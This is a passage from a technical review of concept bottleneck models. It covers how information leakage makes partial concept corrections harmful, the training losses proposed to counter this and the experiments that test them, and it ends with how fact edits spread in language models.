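Partial correction usually makes a model's behavior worse through leakage, where a concept score or residual holds information beyond what the named concept means. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so training can push the model to encode signs of it in the tumor-grade score. A clinician who then corrects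 the grade unknowingly erases the information about spread.

The correction in this example deletes information, whereas in the XOR construction it scrambles information held elsewhere. A residual can also compensate for a concept score's consistent mistakes. Correcting the score then leaves the compensation in place, so the model adjusts for the same mistake twice. This follows the cancelling-errors formula, where B comes from the residual. Verghese and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind explains the harm they observed, and that it grows when the concept list leaves out more of what matters.

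Leakage can make a drop in accuracy unavoidable when concepts are corrected. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts. If a model has no residual and someone corrects every concept, its readout receives only the true concepts. It can't beat that best predictor, so its accuracy must fall by at least the excess. Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts from a collection of skin-lesion images, and a readout trained on the true values of the rest was 84% accurate. If a model scored 90% using its own predictions of those remaining concepts, full correction would lower its accuracy by at least six percentage points, assuming that 84% is the best any predictor could do from their true values.

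Leakage can be severe even when a model's concept predictions look perfect. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task, but one had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concepts. After full correction, the model with more weight on the concepts matched the accuracy of a readout trained on true concept values. The other model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower than that readout's. Its concept scores had all been on the correct side of 0.5 before correction, so its own readout had presumably been relying on exactly where each score fell between 0 and 1.

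Parisini and colleagues identify several conditions that encourage leakage, besides giving the concepts too little weight in training. The score format may be able to hold more than a yes or no. Developers may leave out concepts that the task needs, which increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model tested. The readout may also be too simple for the task, so that part of its calculation shifts into the concept scores, which increased leakage in seven of nine kinds.

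Researchers often check for leakage by correcting a model's concepts and watching how its accuracy changes. Parisini and colleagues describe this as a test with "perfect specificity" and "poor sensitivity", meaning that a poor response to correction always indicates leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

The claim about poor responses seems right for full correction, as long as the comparison is with a similar readout trained on true concepts. The comparison is needed because some readouts are too simple to do the task well. The claim is too strong for partial correction. In the cancelling-errors example, correcting one score raised the loss from 0.4 to 1.0, and correcting both brought it to zero. This could happen even if each score were only a noisy version of its concept, with less information about the grade than the true value. A rise in loss partway through a series of corrections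 is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a poor result at the end.

The other half of the claim matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model that seems to take corrections well. Parisini and colleagues illustrate it with concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the vector that matches the true value. If developers make random corrections during training, the model can learn to put extra hints about the final answer into whichever vector is correct. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because the selected vector contains those hints. The researchers found this pattern in two of their five datasets, including the bird photographs.

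They therefore propose measuring leakage directly. One score compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the final answer with how much the true concept reveals. The other makes the same comparison for what the concepts reveal about each other. Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation between the first score and the shortfall after full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Both scores can also be calculated for individual concepts, which gives some indication of which corrections are risky. But both require true values, so nobody can calculate them for concepts without labels, which include most of what a language model represents.

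## The view that models can be built to take partial corrections well

Most concept bottleneck models never receive corrections during training, yet people expect them to respond well to corrections afterwards. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Receive Help* that this is why some corrections make predictions worse. Ordinary training rewards accurate concepts and accurate answers, but not better answers after a correction. A correction is therefore not guaranteed to help an ordinary model, but on this view that is a defect of its training. Developers can have the model update related concepts after a correction, or train the readout on corrected states.

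### Spreading a correction to related concepts

Someone who corrects "yellow breast" also provides evidence about "yellow belly", which the standard model discards. The model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this evidence by measuring how well a photograph x, a set of concept values c and a species y fit together. A low energy means a good fit:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

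Separate networks compute the three terms, and the weights λ_c and λ_g set how much the last two count. E_global takes all the concepts and the species together, so it links the concepts. The probability of any combination is proportional to e^(−E). When a person corrects some concepts, the model holds those fixed and searches for the species and remaining concept values with the lowest energy. With 112 concepts it can't try every combination, so it treats the yes-or-no values as numbers between 0 and 1, adjusts them step by step to reduce the energy, and rounds them at the end.

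Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, get a similar effect from a single formula. Their network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the raw concept scores, with a mean μ for each score and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary together. If a person corrects concept 1, the mean for concept 2 becomes

μ2 + (Σ21 / Σ11)(η1 − μ1),

where η1 is a raw score chosen to stand for the true value of concept 1.

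Suppose that for a photograph of a yellow warbler, the raw scores for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1, and a covariance of 0.6. These invented numbers give the two concepts probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. When a person says that the bird is mainly yellow, the method sets that concept's score, η1, to the highest value inside the region that holds 99% of the distribution, which is −1 + 2.58 = 1.58. The mean for the crown rises to −0.5 + 0.6 × 2.58 = 1.05, its variance falls to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the probability of a yellow crown rises to 0.72.

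Vandenhirtz and colleagues chose η1 this way because the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues can move a score in the wrong direction. If the model's raw score for "mainly yellow" is already above the 95th percentile, confirming the concept under that rule would lower the score and make a yellow crown look less likely.

But their own rule can overshoot. It treats the bird's raw score as 1.58, when the person said only that the bird is mainly yellow. Conditioning exactly on that yes-or-no answer would raise the probability of a yellow crown to only 0.47. Park blames large shifts like this for making stochastic models less accurate after the first few corrections on two image collections.

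Park's own model avoids the problem by learning a set of profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. One profile in the bird model covered all-black birds of several species, including blackbirds, a grackle and a crow. After a correction, the model multiplies each profile's weight by the true value's probability under that profile, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Confirming a black throat therefore shifts weight toward the all-black profile, which raises the predicted probability of a black crown. The calculation is exact, but the profiles may be wrong.

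Developers can also add this ability to a finished model. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a small extra network that updates the remaining concept values after a person corrects some of them. The training simulates a person who corrects one concept at a time, each time choosing the one whose probability is closest to 0.5, and compares the updated predictions with the true labels after every step. The network can't overwrite values that the person supplied. Training it requires only the labels used to train the original model, and the original model can stay frozen.

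These methods were not designed to update an unlabelled residual, so after a correction the residual can keep compensating for an error that no longer exists. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) therefore put the residual into the same Gaussian as the concepts, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual values that vary with it. They warn that the shift will be small if the model learns only a weak covariance between the concepts and the residual.

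### Training the readout on corrected states

Some concept embedding models already train with random corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues see two faults in this. It treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, and it penalizes a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty. Their alternative, IntCEM, learns a policy for choosing the next concept to correct. At each training step, the method starts from a random set of corrected concepts, and the policy picks T more, one after another. The prediction loss is

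(ℓ_start + γ^T ℓ_end) / (1 + γ^T),

where ℓ_start and ℓ_end are the task losses before and after the T corrections, and γ is at least 1. If γ is 1.1, an error after ten corrections counts 2.6 times as much as an error at the start. The policy learns by imitating an oracle that knows the correct species and always picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of that species.

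This trains the model mainly on helpful corrections. That suits a person who follows the policy's suggestions, but someone who picks other concepts may produce states that training rarely covered. The loss also does not compare ℓ_end with ℓ_start, so it encourages good predictions after correction without directly penalizing a decline.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proposes a simpler addition that needs no policy. Training also minimizes the task loss after full correction,

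L_int = average of ℓ(f(c, z), y),

where c holds the true values of all the labelled concepts and z is the residual. Koh and colleagues' independent model also trains its readout on true concepts, but L_int works alongside the ordinary losses and shapes the residual as well.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga uses L_int to defend leakage. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage lacks information it needs for the task. In one experiment, he kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model limited to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds before any correction, while a model with 500 additional residual values, trained with L_int, identified 73.3%. He argues that the limited model isn't more interpretable either, since 22 concepts can't fully explain the choice of species.

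Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They penalize the total information that the concept layer holds about the input, to remove leakage and make corrections more reliable. That seems sensible when the concept list is nearly complete, but with an incomplete list it risks removing the information that Espinosa Zarlenga wants to keep.

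He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, C the true concepts, Ĉ the model's scores for them and Z the residual. The first condition, *sufficiency*, is

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

It requires the residual to hold all the information about the answer that the input contains and the true concepts lack. The second, *localisation*, applies to each concept i. In the form that Verghese and colleagues use for a model with one shared residual, it is

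I(Y; Ĉ_i | Z, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i),

where −i means all the other concepts. Each score should tell the readout as much about the answer, beyond what it can get from the residual and the other scores, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the residual also contained the model's opinion about red wings, for example, the red-wing score would add too little, and correcting it would leave the duplicate in place.

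Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimizing L_int maximizes sufficiency, provided that the readout is flexible enough and the loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer. For a given residual, the lowest possible value of L_int is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after full correction:

H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the total only by increasing I(Y; Z | C).

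He has no such proof for localisation, but argues that it should follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Reading a corrected concept from the place where the correction appears is simpler than learning to encode the same information again elsewhere. To test this, he trained an image network with no penalty for inaccurate concepts, but wrote the true values of 22 concepts into 22 of its neurons during training. The neurons came to track those concepts anyway, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%. (This measures how well a score separates "present" from "absent", and chance is 50%.)

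The resulting readouts also resembled those of models without leakage. On average, 4.3 of a species' five most heavily weighted inputs were the same in the model with 500 residual values and the model limited to concepts. Without L_int, the average was 2.0.

Verghese and colleagues answer with their XOR construction, in which the readout decodes the residual by comparing it with the model's own score. Localisation holds exactly, because both sides of the condition equal one bit. But the condition compares only amounts of information, which can be equal even when the information differs. The true concept's bit indicates whether the x-ray shows a bone spur. Once the residual is known, the score's bit indicates whether the x-ray shows the other, unlabelled finding, and correcting the score corrupts that bit.

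Sufficiency holds approximately. Ideally, the residual would give someone who knows the true spur value one bit of information about the unlabelled finding. It gives 0.53 bits if the spur score is wrong 10% of the time and 0.92 bits if it is wrong 1% of the time, approaching one bit as errors become rarer. Correction still increases the average loss, however rare the errors are.

The construction shows that meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that a correction is safe. Espinosa Zarlenga partly anticipated this when he wrote that no property of the concept representations alone can ensure a good response to correction, because the response also depends on the readout. The construction is less of a problem for L_int than for the conditions. With the earlier values of b = 3 and p = 0.1, the XOR model's average squared error after correction is at least 0.81 whatever the readout, whereas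 a model whose residual directly records the unlabelled finding has zero error. Strong enough training on L_int should therefore favor the second model.

Spreading the correction to the residual might also help, but only if the covariance can differ between x-rays. The XOR model's score and residual are independent across all x-rays, so a single shared covariance would be zero and leave the residual unchanged. The residual should move in the same direction as the score when the unlabelled finding is absent, and in the opposite direction when it is present. The model of Marcou and colleagues predicts a separate covariance for each input, so it could in principle learn this.

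More seriously, L_int covers only full correction. In the earlier arthritis example with cancelling errors, L_int was already zero, yet correcting only one score made the grades worse.

### Penalizing each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues add a loss for these intermediate states. Let ℓ(S) be the task loss on one case after someone corrects the concepts in S, and let i be the next concept to correct. The monotonic loss is

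L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)),

taken over training cases and over choices of S and i. A correction that raises the loss by 0.29 adds 0.29 to the average, and a correction that lowers the loss adds nothing.

The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so training uses a sample. For each choice, the method picks the size of S, with every size from zero to one less than the number of concepts equally likely. It then shuffles the concepts, puts that many from the front of the list into S, and takes the next one as i. Picking the size first matters because people usually correct only a few concepts. If a coin toss decided whether each of 50 concepts went into S, S would almost always contain between 15 and 35 of them, and training would hardly ever include a first correction.

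When training reduces the penalty L_mono, it treats the concept scores as constants, a technique known as stopping the gradient. Without this, training could reduce the penalty by changing the scores themselves, for instance by making one less accurate so that correcting it looks more helpful. The residual and the readout can still change. In experiments on artificial data, Verghese and colleagues found that stopping the gradient limited an increase in concept errors that L_mono otherwise caused.

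The full training objective is

L_task + λ_c L_concept + λ_int L_int + λ_mono L_mono,

where L_task is the loss on uncorrected predictions, L_concept is the loss on the concept scores, and the λs are weights. The terms work together. L_mono alone could be satisfied by a model whose uncorrected predictions were so bad that any correction improved them, but L_task discourages this. If L_mono reached zero for every possible step, no partial correction could leave the loss higher than it was at the start.

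That would be too much to ask of a model that uses evidence well, because L_mono penalizes increases on individual cases, and even an ideal correction sometimes causes them. In the earlier example of a bird with a hidden wing, the ideal correction's harm of 0.161 would count in full toward L_mono, and the readout could avoid the penalty only by ignoring the wing color. Giving L_mono too much weight could therefore teach a model to underuse corrections.

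### What these methods require

All of these methods need concept labels for training. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier technique that turns one layer of a trained network into a concept bottleneck using only a small set of labelled examples. This reduces the amount of labelling, but someone still has to decide which concepts to label. For a language model, developers can label only a few things, such as whether an answer was correct, so L_int could cover only those.

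*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that making a correction also requires knowing which internal states correspond to each value of a concept, and that standard models don't learn this. These models get around the problem partly by limiting concepts to yes or no. A steering direction in a language model has no equivalent pair of values.

Spreading a correction may introduce new errors unless it is guided by an accurate model of how the variables are related. A language model does some of this spreading automatically, because its later layers recompute after an edit to an earlier one. But values it has already computed, or computes separately from the edited one, don't change, and an ordinary language model has no mechanism for determining which of them should.

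Training on corrected states requires examples of the states that real corrections will produce. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that their random orders may differ from those people choose, and that some orders create implausible combinations of concepts. They suggest sampling plausible states more often. This is harder for a language model because nobody knows which combinations of its internal values are plausible. Ordinary training also exposes a language model's later layers only to states that the model itself produced.

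Espinosa Zarlenga sees a closer connection between the two kinds of model. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activations into many features, to look for features that each respond to a single concept. He regards this as a search for localisation, and steering with such a feature as exploiting benign leakage. By his own argument, though, finding a well-localised feature isn't enough, because the later layers must also respond properly when someone changes it. Developers could train those layers to do this for a few labelled variables, but the benefit might not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. He notes that leakage can severely weaken a model's response to correction on such inputs.

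## Do concept models trained for correction give better corrected predictions?

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues measured how often partial corrections raise the loss, and by how much, in models trained with L_int, which penalizes errors after full correction, and L_mono, which penalizes each correction that raises the loss. In November, Lai and colleagues repeated the main experiment and found that, for the most part, the models in which partial corrections did less harm did not make better predictions after correction.

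The earlier evidence for L_int was about accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained several kinds of leaky model on only 22 bird concepts, some did not become more accurate as he corrected more concepts. Adding L_int made their accuracy rise with each batch of corrections. But average accuracy can rise even if correcting some sets of concepts makes predictions worse, so the newer studies looked at partially corrected states.

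### Harmful states on the way to full correction

Verghese and colleagues began with artificial data, which let them control what the concept list left out. Each case had five named concepts and 2, 5, 10 or 15 hidden ones. The answer was yes or no, and a setting, ω, controlled how much it depended on the hidden concepts, from 0.1 (very little) to 0.9 (almost entirely). The model received 64 noisy mixtures of all the concept values. It had five concept scores, a residual of five numbers and a linear readout. Five concepts allow only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders for making them one at a time, so the researchers tested all of them on each of 10,500 models.

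With neither the L_int nor the L_mono loss, 84% of the correction orders were harmful. Adding L_int made full correction helpful on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding L_mono as well reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono without L_int was less effective at making full correction safe.

Even a model this simple can respond badly to true values. Every part of it is linear, so its uncorrected output is a weighted sum of the 64 inputs. If the readout gives a named concept twice the right weight, or even the wrong sign, the residual can make up the difference exactly, so ordinary training doesn't favor the right weight. A correction changes the concept score but not the residual, so the residual no longer offsets the wrong weight.

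For a more realistic test, Verghese and colleagues used the bird photographs. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 available and trained three models on each list: one with neither loss, one with L_int alone, and one with both. Each model took its input from a fixed, pretrained image network and had a residual of 32 numbers. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, recording the average loss on 2,374 test photographs at each step.

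In models trained without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In models trained with L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction. Adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4% and reduced the largest partial harm found for each list from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before correction stayed close to 78% in all three cases.

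Correction did more harm when the named concepts explained less of the answer. In the artificial data, a higher ω was associated with more harm after full correction and more harmful orders, but not with a larger worst case. For the bird data, Verghese and colleagues scored each list of concepts by how poorly a simple classifier could identify the species from the true values of those concepts. Results were worse on all three measures for lists that left more unexplained, but the differences were modest. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful orders and 0.08 in the largest partial harm.

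Verghese and colleagues blame the model's greater dependence on its residual. The gain-minus-harm identity suggests another reason. If the named concepts carry little information about the answer, correcting them brings less benefit to offset any mistake in how the readout responds.

The experiments can't separate these explanations. Raising ω gave the hidden concepts more weight but also gave the named ones less. Every bird list had 50 concepts, so a list that left more unexplained also had less informative concepts. Even the best of the 80 lists was far from complete, leaving about 60% of the uncertainty about the species by the researchers' measure.

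### How large the harm was

The share of harmful orders, 91.2%, is a poor measure of how much damage corrections do. An order counted as harmful if the average loss at any of its 49 intermediate steps rose by more than 0.00000001 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). With a threshold this low, chance differences among the test photographs could make a correction with no real effect look harmful.

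The sizes of the increases are more informative. In one of Lai and colleagues' later tests on the same kind of bird model, the uncorrected loss was 0.739. A rise of 0.0054 is about 0.7% of that and would lower the typical probability that the model gives to the right species from 47.7% to 47.5%. That rise was the worst average found among roughly 25,000 steps for each list. With L_mono, the corresponding rise was 0.0004, about 0.05% of the loss.

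Some individual photographs show larger changes than these averages. In Lai and colleagues' replication, at least 11% of partial corrections to the L_int models raised the loss on a photograph by more than 0.05, which cuts the probability of the right species by about 5% or more. In the averages, corrections that helped on other photographs mostly offset these rises. Correcting the model on one photograph could therefore make its prediction noticeably worse, even if the same correction is nearly harmless on average.

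The benefits in the bird experiment were just as small. Supplying true values for all 50 concepts improved the L_int models' loss by only 0.0019, or about 0.3%. One likely reason is that Verghese and colleagues used the labels people gave to each photograph, which are much noisier than the species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues and reveal less about the species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues (2026) found that the two sets of labels agree only about 82% of the time. Classifiers trained on the photograph-level labels identified only about 37% of the birds, far fewer than models that were given the photograph.

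So in this test the "true" value was sometimes wrong, and even a correct one added little to the information already in the model's input. This is close to the case where the theorem about free information no longer guarantees any gain, and the outcome depends on whether the readout responds sensibly to the correction.

### How harm can fall without better predictions

Corrections can't harm a model whose predictions don't respond to them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an example from a test in which models classify imaginary robots. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model put every robot in the same class, and corrections rarely changed its prediction. Its accuracy was 87.5% both before and after up to one perfect correction per robot. With the same number of corrections, an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2%. The probabilistic model would look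 safe on a measure of harm, even though correcting it helps less.

Harm from correction can also look low because a model's predictions were already poor. Suppose one model's loss rises from 0.70 to 0.72 after a correction, while another's stays at 0.75. The second model shows no harm, but its predictions are worse than the first's before and after the correction.

Lai and colleagues designed an audit to detect both problems. It applies the same corrections to two models and records the rises in loss (harm) separately from the falls (useful gain), along with the loss before and after correction. For two models A and B that start from different predictions, it uses the identity

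harm_A(S) − harm_B(S) = [R_A(S) − R_B(S)] − [R_A(∅) − R_B(∅)],

where harm has the net meaning that Verghese and colleagues gave it. The first bracket is the difference between the models after correction, and the second is the difference before it. If A shows less harm only because the second bracket is large, its corrected predictions are no better.

The audit can compare only how two models respond to correction by starting both from the same scores. It takes one model's uncorrected scores for the possible answers and, separately for each model, adds the change in scores that correction causes.

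The audit then tests whether a training method has done anything more than shrink the response. Let b be the uncorrected scores and D_j the change that comes from correcting concept j. For models whose readouts simply add up the concepts' effects, the audit replaces the corrected scores with

b + β Σ D_j,

where the sum covers the corrected concepts. Setting β to 1 leaves the model's response as it was, and setting it to 0 makes the model ignore every correction. Lai and colleagues chose β on separate data so that the two models did equal harm there, then compared them on new cases. If an ordinary model with a smaller β did as well as a specially trained one, the special training had no average advantage over turning the response down.

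### Breast ultrasound

The first test used three collections of breast-ultrasound images. The model predicts six features of a lesion, such as its shape and margin, and then whether it is malignant. Two readers had labelled these features independently, and a more senior reader settled their disagreements. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training on corrected states, minimizing either the average loss or the worst loss over the possible corrections to each image. They trained on every combination of the three collections and tested on each collection separately, which gave 21 comparisons.

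When both models started from the average-case model's predictions, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain by more, so its loss after partial correction was higher every time. The table shows results for models trained and tested on the same collection, averaged over all 62 partial corrections.

| Collection | Training | Harm | Useful gain | Gain − harm |
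|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | Average-case | 0.0216 | 0.0427 | 0.0211 |
| Private250 | Worst-case | 0.0135 | 0.0254 | 0.0119 |
| BUSI647 | Average-case | 0.0553 | 0.1129 | 0.0576 |
| BUSI647 | Worst-case | 0.0351 | 0.0739 | 0.0388 |
| BUS-BRA | Average-case | 0.1013 | 0.2187 | 0.1174 |
| BUS-BRA | Worst-case | 0.0622 | 0.1456 | 0.0834 |

Worst-case training mostly made the models respond less to corrections. On the two public collections, worst-case models with a linear readout responded about 0.6 times as strongly as average-case models, although this ratio varied a lot between pairs of models. On one benign lesion that Lai and colleagues show as typical, correcting the shape or margin helped the worst-case model about half as much as the average-case model. Correcting calcifications was the only change that did harm, and it hurt both models equally.

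A developer who chose models by their harm would fix fewer wrong predictions. In an exploratory test, Lai and colleagues corrected two features per image and chose between the two kinds of model by either lowest harm or lowest loss after correction. On the private collection, the models chosen by loss turned 3.2% of all cases from wrong to right and 0.7% from right to wrong, compared with 1.6% and 0.5% for the models chosen by harm. Choosing by harm prevented about one new error per 600 cases but missed about one fix per 60.

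Lai and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they aren't 21 independent confirmations. The models were poor at recognizing the features. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on every feature than always guessing its most common value. They got the lesion's margin right only 27% of the time, compared with 60% for such guessing. The disadvantage of worst-case training came from images where the model got many features wrong. Where it got nearly all of them right, corrected loss didn't clearly differ.

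All of these results came from images the researchers had used while developing the method. They reserved 146 further BUS-BRA cases for one independent test, which compared the two kinds of model after scaling them to do equal harm. Worst-case training again gave the higher corrected loss, by 0.0083, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0014 to 0.0206, so the test was inconclusive.

The result also depends on the starting predictions. On BUS-BRA, with a small neural network as the readout, worst-case training did better by 0.0137 when both models were scaled to equal harm and started from the worst-case model's predictions. The same reversal happened with IntCEM, the model that learns which concept to correct next. Its response was 0.043 worse than a comparable model's when both started from that model's predictions, and 0.049 better when both started from IntCEM's. Each response developed alongside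 one set of starting predictions and may not suit another. A shared start isolates the response, but it pairs one model's predictions with another's response, a hybrid that nobody would deploy.

When each model starts from its own uncorrected predictions, those predictions can matter more than the corrections. IntCEM was the better model to use on BUS-BRA, but mainly because its predictions were better before correction. Its loss at that point was 0.68, compared with 0.98 for the comparable model, and this difference accounted for nearly all of its advantage after correction.

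### The bird models again

Lai and colleagues then repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly drawn lists of concepts, comparing models trained with L_int alone to models trained with both L_int and L_mono. They found much the same pattern as Verghese and colleagues. For all 80 lists, adding L_mono reduced both the share of harmful orders and the largest partial harm, while accuracy barely changed.

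However, L_mono also raised the loss in all 80 lists, whether the researchers measured it before correction, after partial correction or after full correction. The increase was about 0.011. Part of it came from poorly calibrated confidence, which developers can often fix by dividing all of a model's scores by a single well-chosen number. That adjustment reduced the increase to about 0.005. The problem didn't show up in accuracy, which measures only whether the top answer is right, not how much probability it gets.

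By the before-and-after identity, harm falls when the uncorrected loss rises more than the corrected loss, even though the predictions have got worse. Before the adjustment, L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by 0.0042. In those worst states, the corrected loss was 0.0069 higher with L_mono and the uncorrected loss was 0.0111 higher, which gives 0.0069 − 0.0111 = −0.0042.

After the adjustment, the corrected loss in the worst states showed no clear difference. In their worst state, the L_int models' loss was on average 0.0042 above their starting loss, while the models with L_mono started 0.0049 above the L_int models' starting loss. So even in their worst state, the L_int models predicted slightly better than the models with L_mono did before any correction.

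These differences are under 2% of the loss, so L_mono does little harm, though the harm it prevents is also small. The 80 lists share photographs and a training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent lists would be. But two further training runs on ten of the lists gave the same result each time.

The harm depended on how heavily training weighted L_mono. Verghese and colleagues had used a weight of 100, and Lai and colleagues tried lower weights on ten lists. The table shows the change relative to L_int alone, without the confidence adjustment.

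| Weight on L_mono | Largest partial harm | Harmful orders (percentage points) | Loss before correction | Loss after partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −2.2 | +0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | −0.0012 | −7.2 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 |
| 10 | −0.0029 | −26.7 | +0.0033 | +0.0013 |
| 30 | −0.0040 | −43.0 | +0.0065 | +0.0047 |
| 100 | −0.0042 | −38.7 | +0.0121 | +0.0120 |

A weight of 3 gave more than a quarter of the reduction in worst-case harm with almost no drop in performance after correction. Raising the weight from 30 to 100 more than doubled the drop in performance and hardly reduced worst-case harm any further. A developer who wants some protection against harmful steps would do better with a much lower weight than the original study used.

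Lai and colleagues tested how L_mono changes the response itself. They froze everything except the weights that turn concept scores into species scores, so that every model had the same start. After training with L_mono, correcting a single concept did only 8.5% as much harm as without L_mono, but it also brought only 9.3% as much useful gain. When they scaled the two kinds of model to do equal harm, the average harm, gain and loss were nearly identical, differing by at most 0.00003 in the main comparison. Both models still had a useful gain of about 0.0019, so the results didn't match just because the researchers had scaled both responses to nothing.

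Scaling also worked on the fully trained models. Multiplying an L_int model's response by a single number, typically about 0.13, reduced its largest partial harm to L_mono's level. The scaled model also had a lower loss than L_mono before, during and after correction. However, only 45% of L_mono's orders contained a harmful state, compared with 61% for the scaled models.

Although the two models had equal averages, 12% of single corrections in the frozen test helped one model and hurt the other. L_mono changed the direction of the response as well as its size, but the new direction was no more useful on average.

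A likely reason for the lost gain is that L_mono penalizes rises in loss on individual photographs even when a correction lowers the average loss. In models trained with L_mono, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training photographs came from steps that lowered the average loss. Lai and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the best possible linear readout lowers the average loss at every step. L_mono still penalized that readout, and training with an L_mono weight of 10 or more produced a readout that did not use the concepts at all.

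### What survives of the three views

The ultrasound results support the view that accurate information should help. For the average-case models, partial corrections produced about twice as much useful gain as harm on all three collections, even though the models recognized the features poorly. The robot test also shows that the accuracy of corrections matters. When a language model supplied the corrections instead of the true values, one correction raised the ordinary model's accuracy only from 83.9% to 84.7%.

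But the readout has to give the new information the right weight, and bird models often gave it too much. Lai and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models without a residual and looked for the value of β that minimized the loss after correcting one concept. For independent models, whose readout trains on true values, the best β was typically 0.41. The corrections held useful information, but the models overreacted to it. For joint models, the best β was zero, so correcting one concept made the predictions worse on average however much the researchers shrank the response. (The joint models were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might change this.)

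That result supports the view that partial correction isn't guaranteed to improve predictions, and shows that it can do harm even without a residual. The bird experiments of Verghese and colleagues also support this view, because some partial corrections were harmful even in models that responded well to full correction. Neither study found harm nearly as large as the XOR construction allows. At least for birds, the average harm after partial correction was real but small.

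Training can improve corrected predictions, but the two studies support some methods better than others. L_int worked as intended, turning full correction from harmful to slightly helpful. L_mono reduced harm on birds, but this mostly came with smaller useful gains and worse starting predictions. On BUS-BRA, it didn't reliably reduce harm. In one comparison there, harm was 0.054 higher in models trained with L_mono than in those trained without it, until the researchers rescaled the responses.

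Both studies also left the residual unchanged during corrections. Marcou and colleagues tested a model that updates it, using 22 bird concepts and, for a set of animal photographs, only 9 of 85. They report that it predicted better than competing models and still responded well to corrections. They measured accuracy after correcting randomly chosen concepts, so it remains unclear whether updating the residual stops partial corrections from making predictions worse.

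The simplest and most direct method Lai and colleagues tested replaced L_mono with the ordinary task loss on the same partly corrected states. This loss rewards good predictions on those states without comparing them to the previous step. Training this way lowered the bird models' loss after partial correction by between 0.0046 and 0.0072, while L_mono never clearly lowered it at any weight. However, it didn't reduce the largest partial harm, so a developer who judged the models by harm alone would have rejected the method.

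## Do edited facts carry through to related facts in language models?

The concepts in the bird and ultrasound models all fed into a single decision, but in a language model one corrected fact can be relevant to many questions. If a developer corrects the model's answer about who a woman's father is, its answers about her grandparents and siblings should change too. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, and the most common editing methods have no step for working them out.

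### How an edit reaches other facts

Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that hold a fact and change them directly. One of them is ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris. It gives the subject's key k\* a new value v\* in one layer's weight matrix W. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give the new matrix, which in slightly rearranged form is

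Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

C summarizes the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and its inverse makes the edit depend less on directions that many keys share. Multiplying both sides by another subject's key, k, gives the effect on that subject:

Ŵk − Wk = s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

For the edited subject, s is 1. If s is 0.1 for someone else, that person's value moves a tenth as far in the same direction. The edit therefore spreads according to how much the keys overlap, whether or not the facts are related.

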